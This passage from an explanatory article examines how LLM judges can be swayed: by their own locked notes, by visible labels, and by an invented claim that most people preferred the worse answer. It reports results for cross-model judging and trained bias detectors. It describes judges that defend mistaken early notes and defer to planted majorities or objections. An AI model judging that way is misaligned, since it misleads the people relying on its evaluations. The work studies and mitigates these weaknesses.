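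The locked notes could become an earlier verdict that the judge defends. In the drug-trial example, suppose the judge wrongly notes at first that the revised summary still omits the trial's early end. The judge then has to score from that note, and the rule against new evidence prevents it from correcting the mistake. A note can also favour one side without containing a score, such as by calling a summary vague and incomplete. In the published prompt, the labels appear beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a label could influence what evidence the judge records before the notes are locked.

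A low revision rate could mean that the judge's notes are sound or that it can't abandon bad ones. Planting a false note and checking whether the scores follow it could distinguish the two, but Tapwal and colleagues did not run this test. The notes might be safer to rely on if the labels were hidden during the first turn and a separate call checked the quotations against the source.

### A second model and a trained detector

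Using a different model for the second verdict avoids the problem of a judge recognizing its own work. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches no better than GPT-5 did in a new conversation. A second model may also have the advantage of making different mistakes. But any score or note left in the prompt could still sway it, since a note from somebody else swayed all four judges that Brown and colleagues tested.

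Another option is to train a model to check the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, 2025) trained detectors that read a judge's verdict and write an analysis of whether one of four biases affected it. If the detector reports a bias, the judge sees the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector reports no bias or the process reaches a set limit.

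The most relevant of the four is bandwagon bias. The prompt included an invented claim that 90 percent of people preferred one of two answers, always the worse one. A detector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 9.9 points, taking GPT-4o from 52 to 59 percent and Llama-3.1-8B from 35 to 54 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B, instructions to avoid the bias raised accuracy only from 65.6 to 66.4 percent, while the detector raised it to 71.0 percent. Training a model to be a judge was not enough to protect it from the bias. Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, picked the better answer only 1.4 percent of the time when the prompt included the false claim.

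On two outside benchmarks, the same detector raised accuracy by only about two points on average, and a larger one raised it by about five points on one and seven on the other. The detector added about 1.5 seconds and a quarter of a cent to each judgment.

Because the false majority was always wrong, a detector could have learned to reject whatever the majority preferred. Yang and colleagues tested for this with questions on which the majority was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got most of these questions wrong, while one trained on written analyses remained reliable.

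This remedy gives the judge another model's opinion, with reasons. On a two-option question, a report of bias amounts to a recommendation of the other answer, and judges often yield to objections even when their first verdict was right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from deference to a detector that is usually correct. The largest detector identified bias correctly 83 percent of the time. Giving judges false reports of bias would show how many correct verdicts they abandon.
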